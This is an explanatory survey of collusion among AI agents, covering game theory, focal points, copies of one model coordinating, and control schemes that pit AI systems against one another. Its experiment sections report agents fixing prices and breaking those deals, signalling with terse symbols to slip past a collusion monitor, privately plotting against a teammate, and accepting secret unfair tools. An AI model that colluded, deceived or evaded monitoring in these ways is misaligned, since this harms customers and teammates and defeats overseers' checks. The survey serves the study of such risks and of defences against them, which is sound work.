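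Similar agents can often coordinate without reasoning about what the others know. A language model turns the text it receives into probabilities for what to write next, so two instances of a model that receive the same text have the same probabilities. If a model chooses a price of 50 with probability 0.8 and a price of 49 with probability 0.2, two instances will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If the other agent runs on a model with those two probabilities reversed, they will match with probability only 0.32. Instances of one model also tend to interpret an abbreviation or a terse note in the same way, as they did on the boards that OpenAI's agents used in 2026. The effect weakens when their contexts differ. Berdoz and colleagues' agents ran on the same model within each group, but they started from different numbers and often failed to agree.

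Two copies of an agent can make the same choice without expecting to. For the two shops with little spare stock, a high price is worth the risk only if the other shop is at least two thirds likely to charge it too. Copies that don't know they are copies may each put that probability at one half, so both charge the low price, the outcome neither prefers. If each knows that the other is a copy with the same instructions, and that the other knows this too, it can expect the other to find the same arguments persuasive. That may make both confident enough to charge the high price. In the prisoner's dilemma, undercutting is still the best choice under standard game theory, even against a copy.

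*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that some models can partly exploit the knowledge that they are playing a copy of themselves. This knowledge helps in games where both players should choose the same action, but hurts in games where they should choose different ones. The advantage can also shrink when players have more actions. DeepSeek-R1 14B did well in nearly all types of game with two actions, but in only one type with three.

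Copies of the same model may have trouble choosing different actions. If two warehouse robots run on the same model and each independently picks aisle 3 nine times out of ten and aisle 4 otherwise, they will collide 82% of the time, compared with half the time if each tossed a coin. Copies may likewise find it easier to fix one price than to divide customers, since dividing customers requires each to accept a different share.

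Messages can break the tie, but not if everyone sends them at once. *AgentsNet* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro agents that had to divide into groups so that neighbours were never in the same one. After too many proposed group 2, several switched to group 3 at the same time and conflicted again. Two of them then wrote to each other that their messages must have crossed. Each had worked out what the other had and hadn't seen, but too late to prevent the clash.

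In the limiting case, agents can read each other's source code. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself makes cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a player who changes the program loses the other's cooperation. Critch and colleagues (2022) studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will, so the programs need not be identical. Present language models don't meet these conditions. Their behaviour depends on billions of weights, on prompts and usually on random sampling, and nobody can prove from the weights what an agent will do. An agent also usually can't see another agent's weights or prompt, or check that the ones it is shown are the ones the other agent runs on.

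### Focal points

When two people must name the same number between 1 and 100 to win a prize, and can't talk, they succeed far more often than chance would predict. Many choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such options focal points, because each person picks them expecting the other to find them obvious too.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One version asked participants only to choose an answer, and another asked them to match an unseen partner. The main comparison with people used seven open-weight models. When participants weren't asked to coordinate, the models matched one another more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions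 and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Much of the models' matching therefore came from their similarity to one another, whereas people gained more from thinking about their partner.

Models from the same family matched each other's answers more often, but more reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in a shuffled list. Two agents that do this will pick different answers if their lists are in different orders. Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above.

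The obvious option can also depend on who knows what. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave pairs of identical models four words and asked them to pick the same one without communicating. Each model had a profession. For a nurse and a pilot, the words might be "syringe", "cockpit", "uniform" and "house". If both know both professions, "uniform" is the natural choice. If only the nurse knows the other's profession, both should choose "cockpit", because the pilot has no reason to think of hospitals. If neither knows the other's profession, "house" is the best choice. Each model's prompt specified who knew which professions, and that the other model knew this too.

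Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always chose the expected word in the first two cases. When one player knew more, most of the other 13 models did so only 20% to 30% of the time, often because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini did poorly unless it was prompted to think about what its partner knew. In their written reasoning, models treated something they alone knew as if both players knew it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also created the word lists and graded the reasoning, which may have favoured it, and most of the other models were small.

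Numbers can serve as focal points too. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, first published in January 2026, Buscemi and colleagues told pairs of GPT-4o agents to send each other ten numbers before playing a game, without giving the numbers any meaning. The agents mostly repeated numbers from the payoff table. In a game where both did best by cooperating, 65% of the numbers they sent were 5, the reward for mutual cooperation. In repeated games, cooperation with these messages had a correlation of 0.49 with cooperation when agents could use ordinary language. The correlation was 0.44 when agents sent no messages, so the games themselves explain much of the resemblance.

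The October version of *When Numbers Start Talking* adds three more models and tests whether agents respond to the numbers they receive. In one-shot games, actions were statistically linked to the messages in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and personalities. No link appeared in any of 53 combinations when ordinary software generated the numbers at random. But the link did appear in 23 of 57 combinations when the models were asked for random numbers with no mention of communication. The agents therefore responded to patterns in each other's numbers, but they did not necessarily share a code.

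In the stag hunt, an agent could make different choices after the same exchange of numbers. In 18 of 50 games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent a row of 4s, the reward for hunting the stag together, and the selfish one replied with 3s, the reward for hunting hares alone. The cooperative agent then hunted the stag in nine of these games and hares in the other nine.

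## What must agents share for collusion to last?

Two agents may charge the same high price because they agreed on it in messages, or because they run on the same model and tend to pick the same number. Either way, each could earn more in the short term by undercutting the other. Collusion lasts only if an agent that cheats loses more later than it gains at first, so the agents need some way to notice cheating and respond to it. They also need some shared understanding of the arrangement, though not necessarily a complete plan.

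### When does cheating stop paying?

Suppose two shops compete round after round. Each earns 10 a round if both charge a high price and 4 if both charge the competitive price. A shop that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 18 in that round. Both follow the grim trigger strategy, which is to charge the high price until someone undercuts, then charge the competitive price forever.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. It can reflect impatience or doubt about whether there will be a next round. An agent that values all rounds equally, but whose operator has a 10% chance of replacing it after each round, behaves as if δ were 0.9.

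A shop that keeps to the high price expects

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

A shop that undercuts expects 18 now and 4 in every later round:

18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping to the high price is at least as good when 10 ≥ 18(1 − δ) + 4δ, which means that δ must be at least 8/14, or 0.57. In general,

δ ≥ (cheating profit − collusive profit) / (cheating profit − competitive profit)

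The threshold is one third for the two shops with ample stock, whose profits were 5, 4 and 2, so even fairly impatient agents can sustain the high price when they play repeatedly.

The calculation assumes that the rival sees the lower price immediately. If cheating goes unseen for two rounds, the cheating agent earns 18 twice before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 8/14, so δ must be at least 0.76. For k rounds, the condition is δ^k ≥ 8/14.

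| Rounds before the rival notices | Lowest δ that sustains the high price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

### A shared plan doesn't supply the motive

Suppose δ is 0.5 and both shops have perfect common knowledge of the plan, including the threat to retaliate. Keeping to the high price is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 22, so both undercut despite their common knowledge. If δ is 0.6, keeping to the high price is worth 25 and undercutting is worth 24, so the plan is stable.

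Common knowledge can therefore help agents settle on a plan that is already stable, but it can't give them a reason to keep to one that isn't in their interest. Farrell points out in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that the standard theory of repeated games covers how firms keep to a common understanding but assumes that they have already reached one.

Patience also affects how sure an agent must be that the other will cooperate before it tries to collude. Suppose a shop that charges high alone earns nothing in that round, and each shop either follows the grim trigger rule or charges the competitive price throughout. With δ at 0.6, following the rule is worthwhile only if the other shop is at least 80% likely to follow it. With δ at 0.9, a probability of 8% is enough, because a failed attempt costs 4 once, while a successful one earns 6 more than competition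 in every later round. Very patient agents can therefore try to raise prices together on slight evidence, without anything close to common knowledge of the plan.

Experiments with people suggest that explicit threats to punish cheating help sustain collusion. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, studied a game in which cooperation is stable if the players share an understanding that cheating will bring punishment. Credible threats of punishment helped collusion more than any other kind of message, and promises to collude also helped. When participants had to choose from a limited set of messages, they made no credible threats, although the set allowed them to threaten punishment. Agents that write free text aren't restricted to a limited set of messages.

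Cooper and Kühn also let participants renegotiate, which made collusion easier in their experiment. In theory, renegotiation might weaken a cartel, because retaliation also hurts the shop that retaliates, and a cheat who expects forgiveness has less to fear.

### How much of the plan must they share?

Members of a human cartel often avoid discussing a full plan, because the discussion would be evidence against them. Harrington (2017), in *A theory of collusion with partial mutual understanding*, asks how much they can leave out. His firms sell similar products, see one another's prices after every round and start at the competitive price. They have common knowledge that all of them are rational, and of the following expectations:

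- If one firm raises its price, the others will at least match it in the next round.
- They will match increases only up to a cap, which is the highest price that permanent retaliation could sustain.
- If any firm fails to do this, all of them will return to the competitive price for good.

They don't know who will raise the price first, when, or by how much.

An invented example shows what they lose by not knowing. Two shops have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. The competitive price is 4, at which each earns 32. The best joint price is 6, at which each earns 36. With δ at 0.6, a complete plan to charge 6 is stable, because keeping to it is worth 90 to each shop and the most profitable undercut is worth 88.5.

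Now suppose they share only the expectation that each will match the other's increases. If A raises its price from 4 to 5, it earns 30 instead of 32 until B matches it, and both earn 35 in every round after that. At this δ, one extra unit in every later round is worth 1.5 now, so A gives up 2 to gain 4.5, which makes raising its price first worthwhile. If A then goes from 5 to 6, it earns 30 instead of 35 for one round and 36 instead of 35 afterwards. It would give up 5 to gain 1.5, so it stays at 5.

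A might still raise its price further if it thought B would respond with another increase. Harrington rules this out by working down from the cap. Suppose prices move in steps of 0.5.

1. Neither shop raises its price to 6, because the other would only match it.
2. A rise to 5.5 pays only if the other shop then goes on to 6. Each shop knows that the other is rational and won't do this, so neither goes to 5.5.

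Smaller price steps leave more prices to rule out, and ruling out each one requires another level of "A knows that B knows". Harrington proves that, in general, prices never fall and settle no higher than roughly the price at which leading stops being worthwhile. That price is always above the competitive price and below the highest price that a complete plan could sustain.

Prices may also never rise. If each shop expects the other to lead, both can rationally wait at 4 indefinitely. Harrington shows that learning almost always solves this problem if firms start by assigning some probability to every price path consistent with their shared expectations, then update those probabilities as they observe prices. A shop that has waited long enough concludes that its rival isn't going to lead, and raises its own price.

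The cost of leading a price increase can be large in real markets. Harrington cites research on petrol stations in Quebec City, where a station priced more than two cents above the city's lowest price lost 35% to 50% of its daily sales. In Perth, Shell led more than 85% of price increases until a new law made stations keep their prices unchanged for 24 hours. Leading then became more expensive, and the three large firms shared the role much more evenly.

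Sellers can avoid this cost by announcing an increase in advance. Harrington describes American airlines that published fare rises with a future start date, waited to see whether the others announced the same, and withdrew the rise if they didn't. An agent that posts "From noon, nobody sells below 50" likewise loses no sales while it waits for replies. Fast pricing software also reduces the cost, because the leader loses sales only briefly if a rival responds within seconds. Shorter rounds bring δ closer to 1. In the example, the price at which leading stops being profitable is 12/(3 − δ), which rises from 5 at δ = 0.6 to 5.7 at 0.9 and 5.97 at 0.99. Very fast agents could therefore reach almost the full collusive price without settling who leads.

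People collude more effectively when they can converse freely. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (2016) reports laboratory markets in which sellers could either announce prices or write freely to one another. When the sellers differed from one another, announcements raised prices, but there was little sign of coordination. Free messaging led sellers to coordinate on high prices in every market structure, and its advantage over announcements was larger when there were more sellers and when the sellers differed. In those markets, it is hardest to guess what the others will consider a fair arrangement.

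### Reports that nobody can check

Harrington's firms can see each other's prices, but when firms can offer secret discounts, each sees only its own sales, which may fall for many reasons besides a rival's discount. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) shows that such firms can sustain higher profits by telling one another how much they have sold, even if nobody can verify the reports.

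The reports work because the shops' sales move together when their prices are similar. Suppose that when both shops charge the high price, each has a weak day half the time, and their days match (both weak or both strong) 90% of the time. If B secretly undercuts A, A has a weak day 60% of the time, and B's own sales no longer help it predict A's. Each evening the shops report their sales simultaneously, and if the reports differ, the shops compete forever after.

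A shop that has kept to the plan does best to report truthfully, because its own sales are the best guide to what the other shop will report. If B has undercut, it does best to write "weak", which matches A's report only 60% of the time. Undercutting therefore raises the chance of a mismatch from 10% to 40%.

Suppose an agent's profit per round is 18 if it cheats, 10 if it colludes and 4 if it competes. Let δ be the discount factor and G the value of colluding rather than competing from now on. Colluding earns 6 more this round and continues with probability 0.9, so G = 6 + 0.9δG, or 6/(1 − 0.9δ). Cheating gains 8 at once but loses 0.3δG on average, so it doesn't pay if δ is at least 0.89.

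Without the reports, A could retaliate after every weak day of its own. But cheating would raise the risk of retaliation only from 50% to 60%. Frequent false alarms would also make the cartel worth little, so a cheater would lose at most 1.2 from the added risk. No δ would be high enough to prevent cheating under that rule.

The reports don't make the cartel safe, because honest shops disagree one day in ten and would soon start a permanent price war by accident. A shorter war would cost them less. But the example shows that agents can use a shared channel to police a plan as well as to make one. An overseer who sees only truthful sales figures on the channel could miss that the agents are using them this way.

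### High prices without messages

Pricing programs can learn to charge high prices without communicating. Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran simulations with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward each one brings in each situation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that independent Q-learning programs in a standard pricing game systematically learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had programmed them to collude and they couldn't communicate.

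High prices alone don't show that the programs were colluding. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a lower price would earn more. Its high price would then be a mistake that a better program would exploit. To tell the difference, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other. The rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This response makes the high price stable in the repeated game, and it meets the strictest definition of tacit collusion, which is based on how each agent would react to the other.

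The punishment was temporary, but temporary punishment can be enough to deter cheating. If an agent earns 18 by cheating, 10 by colluding and 4 while being punished, cheating gains it 8. One round of punishment costs it at most 6, which is too little to cancel that gain. With a discount factor of δ, three rounds cost 6(δ + δ² + δ³), which exceeds 8 when δ is above about 0.65.

Calvano's programs learned only from their own profits, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices and found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt substantially changed the prices. They identified concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices, which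 therefore seem to come at least partly from agents expecting retaliation and not just from similar models picking similar numbers.

Messages are therefore not necessary for high prices, but the programs in the simulations could watch each other's prices for as long as they needed. Agents that meet only a few times, can't see each other's prices, or have to divide customers between them have much more to gain from exchanging messages.

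### Is collusion among AI agents fragile?

Many plans for controlling powerful AI systems use some systems to check others, and would fail if all the systems colluded against the people in charge. Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent this. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates an argument from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, with a list of conditions that help or hinder collusion.

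| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| The plan survives if some defect | The plan fails if anyone defects |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't see |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | No shared knowledge of the strategic situation |

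Drexler proposes dividing large tasks so that the right-hand column holds. Some systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan with the help of AI advisers, specialised agents carry it out, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people. He thinks designers would want much of this anyway, because independent critics improve the answers. His argument requires only that some arrangement of this kind works, not that every group of AI systems fails to collude.

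The repeated-game condition supports several rows of the table. Suppose n sellers share a joint profit of 100 equally, a seller that undercuts takes all of it for one round, and all sellers earn nothing when they compete. The threshold for δ is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. A system that makes a single decision and can't be rewarded or punished later has a δ of zero, so retaliation can't sustain a cartel.

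Drexler's critics reply that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it, whatever their designers had arranged. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the systems could learn enough about one another to cooperate, or that they would all gain.

Giving the systems opposed aims is hard, though, because even competitors can both gain by colluding. Suppose two systems each want sole control of the same resource, and an overseer will give it to neither. If they join forces against the overseer and then toss a coin for the resource, each has a one-half chance of getting it instead of none. They would be indifferent to this deal only if each considered the other's success as bad as its own success was good. Similarly, the two shops compete for customers, but both gain when customers pay more. A designer can move closer to true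 opposition by rewarding a critic for every fault it proves, provided that training gives the critic exactly that aim.

### Many instances, one model

The most important objection for present systems is that a designer may not have many different participants. Operators often run many instances of one model because that is cheaper and simpler than running many models.

Suppose ten critics review a dishonest proposal, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If all ten are instances of one model that receive the same text and always respond alike, the chance is 20%, the same as with one critic. If the instances had different prompts, the chance would be somewhere in between. The fact that a single defector can expose collusion therefore gives little protection when all the agents make the same choice.

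Copies also tend to make matching choices without communicating, so limiting their communication does less to prevent coordination. The argument that large groups have trouble colluding assumes that each member decides independently.

An operator can defend against collusion among copies of a model by counting their agreement as the word of one witness. It can also save an agent's state and rerun it with altered information to see whether its answer changes, or deny agents a shared clock so they can't time their actions together. None of this makes copies independent, and a single copy working alone would be no more trustworthy. Using different models is the better remedy, and there is some evidence for it. According to Idowu and colleagues, Keppo et al. (2025) found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and when they were more diverse. But models from different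 companies may also resemble one another if they learned from much the same text.

The risk of collusion also depends a lot on what operators choose to build. Drexler regards the conditions in the left-hand column as unnecessary and often undesirable, but long memories, free messaging and shared logs make agents more useful on long tasks. An operator who adds them for that reason also makes collusion easier.

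### What breaks up human cartels

Cartels between people often collapse because a member confesses. Under a leniency programme, the first company to report a cartel and provide evidence escapes punishment. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the European truck makers' cartel. In 2016 the European Commission fined its members 2.93 billion euros, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion.

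Leniency works by making members doubt one another. Suppose the authorities are investigating the two shops. If both keep silent, the authorities have a 20% chance of proving the case and fining each shop 50. Otherwise the cartel continues, which is worth 25 to each, so silence is worth 10 on average. If one shop confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays 50. If both confess, each has an even chance of confessing first.

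| | B keeps silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps silent** | 10, 10 | −50, 0 |
| **A confesses** | 0, −50 | −25, −25 |

A does better to keep silent only if it thinks B is at least 71% likely to do the same. Without leniency, a shop that confessed would be fined 50 for certain, so neither shop would have a reason to confess. If the cartel's future were worth 10 instead of 25, mutual silence would be worth −2, and each shop would do better to confess whatever it expected the other to do. Idowu and colleagues likewise warn that leniency becomes ineffective when future collusion is worth more than immunity.

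Leniency works even less well when the agents are copies of one model. A shop that is sure its rival will make the same choice compares 10 if both stay silent with −25 if both confess, so it stays silent. A leniency scheme for AI agents would probably work best between different models with different owners, where collusion was already hardest.

Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) that doesn't depend on a confession. It guarantees the revenue of whichever pricing agent cuts its price first, but pays out only if the others retaliate. Suppose it tops the cheat's profit up from 4 to 10 in every round of retaliation. Cheating then brings 18 once and 10 afterwards, which is better than 10 throughout at any δ below 1. If the agents understand this, they never collude and the scheme costs nothing. Somebody must still fund the guarantee and tell retaliation apart from ordinary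 competition. Idowu and colleagues add that agents might learn to take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

Whistleblowers can come from outside the cartel. An operator can pay agents a bounty for reporting others, or place an agent on the channel only to watch. Such an agent has an advantage over a human informant because it can hand over the complete messages with their times. But a bounty also rewards false accusations against competitors, and somebody has to check every report. Colluding agents may also learn to shut out an agent that has reported them.

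Leniency and whistleblowing both depend on somebody knowing about the collusion. A Q-learning program that has drifted into high prices has no plan that it could reveal, whereas language-model agents that have discussed a price floor have left a record of the discussion.

Audits can find collusion that nobody reports. Regulators already screen bids and prices for suspicious patterns, and Idowu and colleagues recommend that operators log messages, actions and changes to shared memory, and audit some of them at random so that agents can't predict when they will be checked. Copies make audits harder too, because their prices may match even when they aren't colluding. The auditor also needs to know what competitive prices would be, which may be unclear in a new market.

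Audits deter collusion only if the expected penalty exceeds the profit. If colluding brings in 6 more per round than competing and an audit catches it one round in ten, the penalty must exceed 60. In a simulation by Chica et al. (2024), which Idowu and colleagues recount, Q-learning programs that set prices for competing platforms reliably learned to collude until the researchers added a penalty to the learning process for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. The penalty may have worked partly by discouraging programs from raising prices first, since a program that raises its price alone is above the average, while programs that all charge the same high price are not.

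Those programs couldn't avoid the penalty, but a developer can rename, slightly modify or restart a deployed agent at almost no cost, and the new version may begin with a clean record. In that case, fines and bans on the agent itself deter very little. Penalizing the company that deploys the agent is a stronger deterrent, although the company may not have known that its agent was colluding.

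## Does giving AI agents a channel lead them to collude in experiments?

In experiments so far, giving agents a channel has led them to talk about collusion much more reliably than it has changed what they do. Agents often discuss joint plans that they never carry out, so researchers have to look at their actions as well as their messages. Researchers also have to run the same agents with and without a channel to tell whether messages caused high prices, because pricing programs can reach high prices without exchanging any messages.

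### Messages among competing sellers

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* compares auctions with and without a channel between sellers. Five buyers and five sellers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. When a bid met or exceeded an asking price, the two agents traded at the midpoint. The researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In ten sessions each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in ten others it couldn't. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

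The sellers' instructions were to maximize profit and didn't mention colluding, though the researchers expected capable models to take the channel itself as a hint. Buyers couldn't read the channel. Each seller saw the other sellers' messages from the previous round in its prompt, which explained that they would see its own message at the start of the next round. A proposal could therefore become common knowledge among the sellers if each assumed that the others had the same instructions.

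Sellers with the channel scored higher when another model rated their written reasoning for signs of coordination on a scale from 1 to 4. They asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices grew more alike during the session. Without the channel, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds.

The effect on actual trades is much less clear. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Sellers made less total profit with messages, $451 per session compared with $613 without, although that difference is also uncertain. A seller's profit on a trade is the price minus $80, so these averages imply very roughly 40 trades per session with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. Each missed trade loses $20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared. If the estimate is right,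 the sellers' high asking prices hurt buyers mainly by preventing trades, which also reduced the sellers' own profit.

The researchers also ran sessions in which the sellers' messages were monitored. They warned sellers that colluding could cost them their trading licence, and had another model score the messages each round. If that model ever gave the highest score for collusion, sellers could then send only five characters at a time. Some then sent "~" or "↓", which the researchers read as signals to hold or lower prices. The average trade price was $86.24, clearly below the $90.52 in unmonitored sessions. The warning, the monitoring and the message limit were used together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. All the sellers could see an arrow, but they might have disagreed about how large a price change it meant.

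In another condition, each seller received a message from its chief executive threatening to decommission it unless it kept healthy profit margins. Trade prices rose to $96.26 and stayed almost as high when the researchers added the overseer. But the threat gave each seller a reason to keep its price high whatever the others did. The paper suggests that the sellers may have been more reluctant to lower their prices without colluding.

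The choice of model had a smaller effect. Trade prices averaged $91.44 when all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1, $88.63 when they all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 in mixed groups. Using different models didn't make the sellers worse off. Mixed groups had the highest average profit, though the profit intervals overlap widely.

Agents in a second auction benchmark made much more explicit proposals. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes agents that could message each other but were given no hint that they should coordinate. DeepSeek R1 proposed a minimum asking price of $70 "to protect profits" and asked the others whether they agreed. In another game, it proposed $110 and asked for confirmation. OpenAI's o4-mini suggested that every seller ask $102 to raise the clearing price. The benchmark's analyst gave each of these games an "illegality score" of 10 out of 10.

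These agents asked for agreement to find out whether the others had read the plan and would follow it. The messages are good evidence of attempted price-fixing, but a proposal doesn't show that the other sellers complied or that buyers paid more. In the double auction, sellers could coordinate their asking prices without profiting from it.

### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, runs much longer experiments in which agents manage a business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version, in which the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, handling its stock, prices and negotiations with suppliers. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, according to TechFeed. Unlike the auction messages, an email reaches only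 the agents it is addressed to.

In an Arena run reported by Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. The price of bottled water rose to $3, at the expense of the simulated customers, and the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The agent's own account is weak evidence that its messages caused the rise.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in a later round against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion. In the lab's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference may be due to chance, since a gap at least this wide would appear in about one comparison in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels.

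Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to arrange a cartel. Andon Labs found that this didn't fully explain the difference, because the share of emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5. All the models compared could send email, so the results can show which model used the channel to collude most, but not how much lower prices would have been without it.

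Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed. The models emailed one another under human pseudonyms. Each knew the others were AI systems, but not which models they were. They began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

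GPT-5.6 Sol had the motive described earlier, since a seller that plans to undercut its rivals still wants them to expect a high price. According to TechFeed, it finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. (Vending Times gives $11,182 for Opus 5, but that matches its average when it ran a machine without competitors.) One round isn't enough to tell whether breaking its word earned GPT-5.6 Sol the extra money. But the agent that proposed the price floor also undercut it, so counting proposals is a poor way to count cartels.

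### A private channel inside a team

Collusion can also occur among agents that are supposed to work together. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied simulated teams with a shared goal and gave some members a private channel. In the main setting, six agents each represented a software engineer and chose at most one task. Each agent knew its own skills and free hours, so it had to tell the others which tasks suited it. The team earned more points for finishing important tasks at low cost and lost points if two agents claimed the same task.

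Nakamura and colleagues had set the scoring rule, so they could calculate the team's best possible result. The team's shortfall from that result is called regret. A large regret could mean that some agents colluded, but it could also mean that the team was disorganised. The researchers therefore also calculated a regret for each agent, which is how much more it could have earned if it alone had changed its choice.

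Suppose two agents share a private channel. Each could have earned 1 more point by choosing differently, while each of the other four agents could have earned 4 more. The pair's "coalition advantage" is then 4 − 1 = 3. A positive number means that the pair did better for itself than its teammates did for themselves, but it doesn't show what the pair intended. Another model read the messages and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion, so the researchers could compare what the agents said with what they did.

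In the first version of the study, from February 2026, two GPT-4.1-mini agents with a private channel raised their coalition advantage by 18.5% over teams without a private channel. Their messages showed little sign of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues call this "hidden collusion", which may be an overstatement, because two agents that can exchange extra messages may simply be better able to avoid interfering with each other. To separate the effect of extra communication from the effect of secrecy, the researchers would have to give the same two agents an equally large extra channel that their teammates could read.

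Kimi K2 agents planned to collude but didn't act on their plans. In one team, an agent called Zelda wrote privately to its partner, Lennie, that it would claim a task their teammate Francesco had already chosen, so that Francesco would switch to another. The researchers hadn't told either of them to scheme. Overall, these plans gave the Kimi pairs little advantage.

To test whether other agents were taking the good tasks first, the researchers let the colluding pair act before everyone else. The pair still didn't gain significantly. Better tasks were available, but the agents didn't choose them. An overseer that read only the messages would have missed GPT-4.1-mini's gain and flagged Kimi plans that had almost no effect.

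A later version of the study covers 19 models and compares ten matched pairs of runs for each. The researchers picked the two agents at random, described the private and public channels in the same way, and gave no hint that the agents should collude. The results show that what agents say can differ greatly from what they do.

| Effect of adding a private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
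|---|---|---|
| Signs of collusion in messages, 19 models | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage, 19 models | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |
| Signs of collusion in messages, GPT-4.1-mini | +0.13 | −0.01 to 0.26 |
| Coalition advantage, GPT-4.1-mini | +2.18 | 0.07 to 4.30 |

Across the 19 models, the channel clearly increased collusive talk but brought no reliable gain. The models whose messages became more suspicious weren't the ones whose advantage grew most. The GPT-4.1-mini rows come from a follow-up with 50 pairs of runs, which supports the original finding that these agents gained while saying little. The researchers chose this model because its gain was large in the first ten runs, so they treat the result as exploratory.

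In some other runs, agents were told to collude. The simplest prompt told two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. Kimi K2 pairs given only this prompt gained a larger advantage than pairs also told to deceive or manipulate their teammates. An agent can put effort into misleading others and still fail to pick the task that benefits it most.

### Who can talk to whom?

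Nakamura and colleagues also found less unprompted collusion on the private channel when every team member could write to every other. In a separate test, agents had to schedule meetings, and the researchers planted agents among them that spread lies, such as the claim that a colleague would be away all week. Scheduling generally got worse as the number of lying agents grew.

But the lies often failed to take hold in networks where every agent was linked to all the others or to one central agent. Any two agents were at most two links apart, so agents could check a claim with others nearby. This fits the earlier point that a false statement on a shared channel reaches every reader who knows it is false. A shared channel can help agents agree on a harmful plan, but it can also help the intended victims discover the deception.

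An agent's job sometimes mattered more than its links to other agents, because agents with complete common knowledge of a plan can still lack the means to carry it out. In a simulated hospital system, researchers told small groups of agents to help themselves or damage the whole system. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims with every model tested. Groups of only department agents often failed, because they could do little except change the schedule.

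### Would an agent accept a secret channel?

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a private channel without asking whether they wanted one, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let each agent decide. They offered one of four players a secret tool that provided either private messages with a partner or strategic hints for both. They told the agent that the advantage was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also accepted.

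Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. The researchers then changed the description but kept the tools the same. The table gives the percentage of agents that accepted the private channel.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns raised |
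|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
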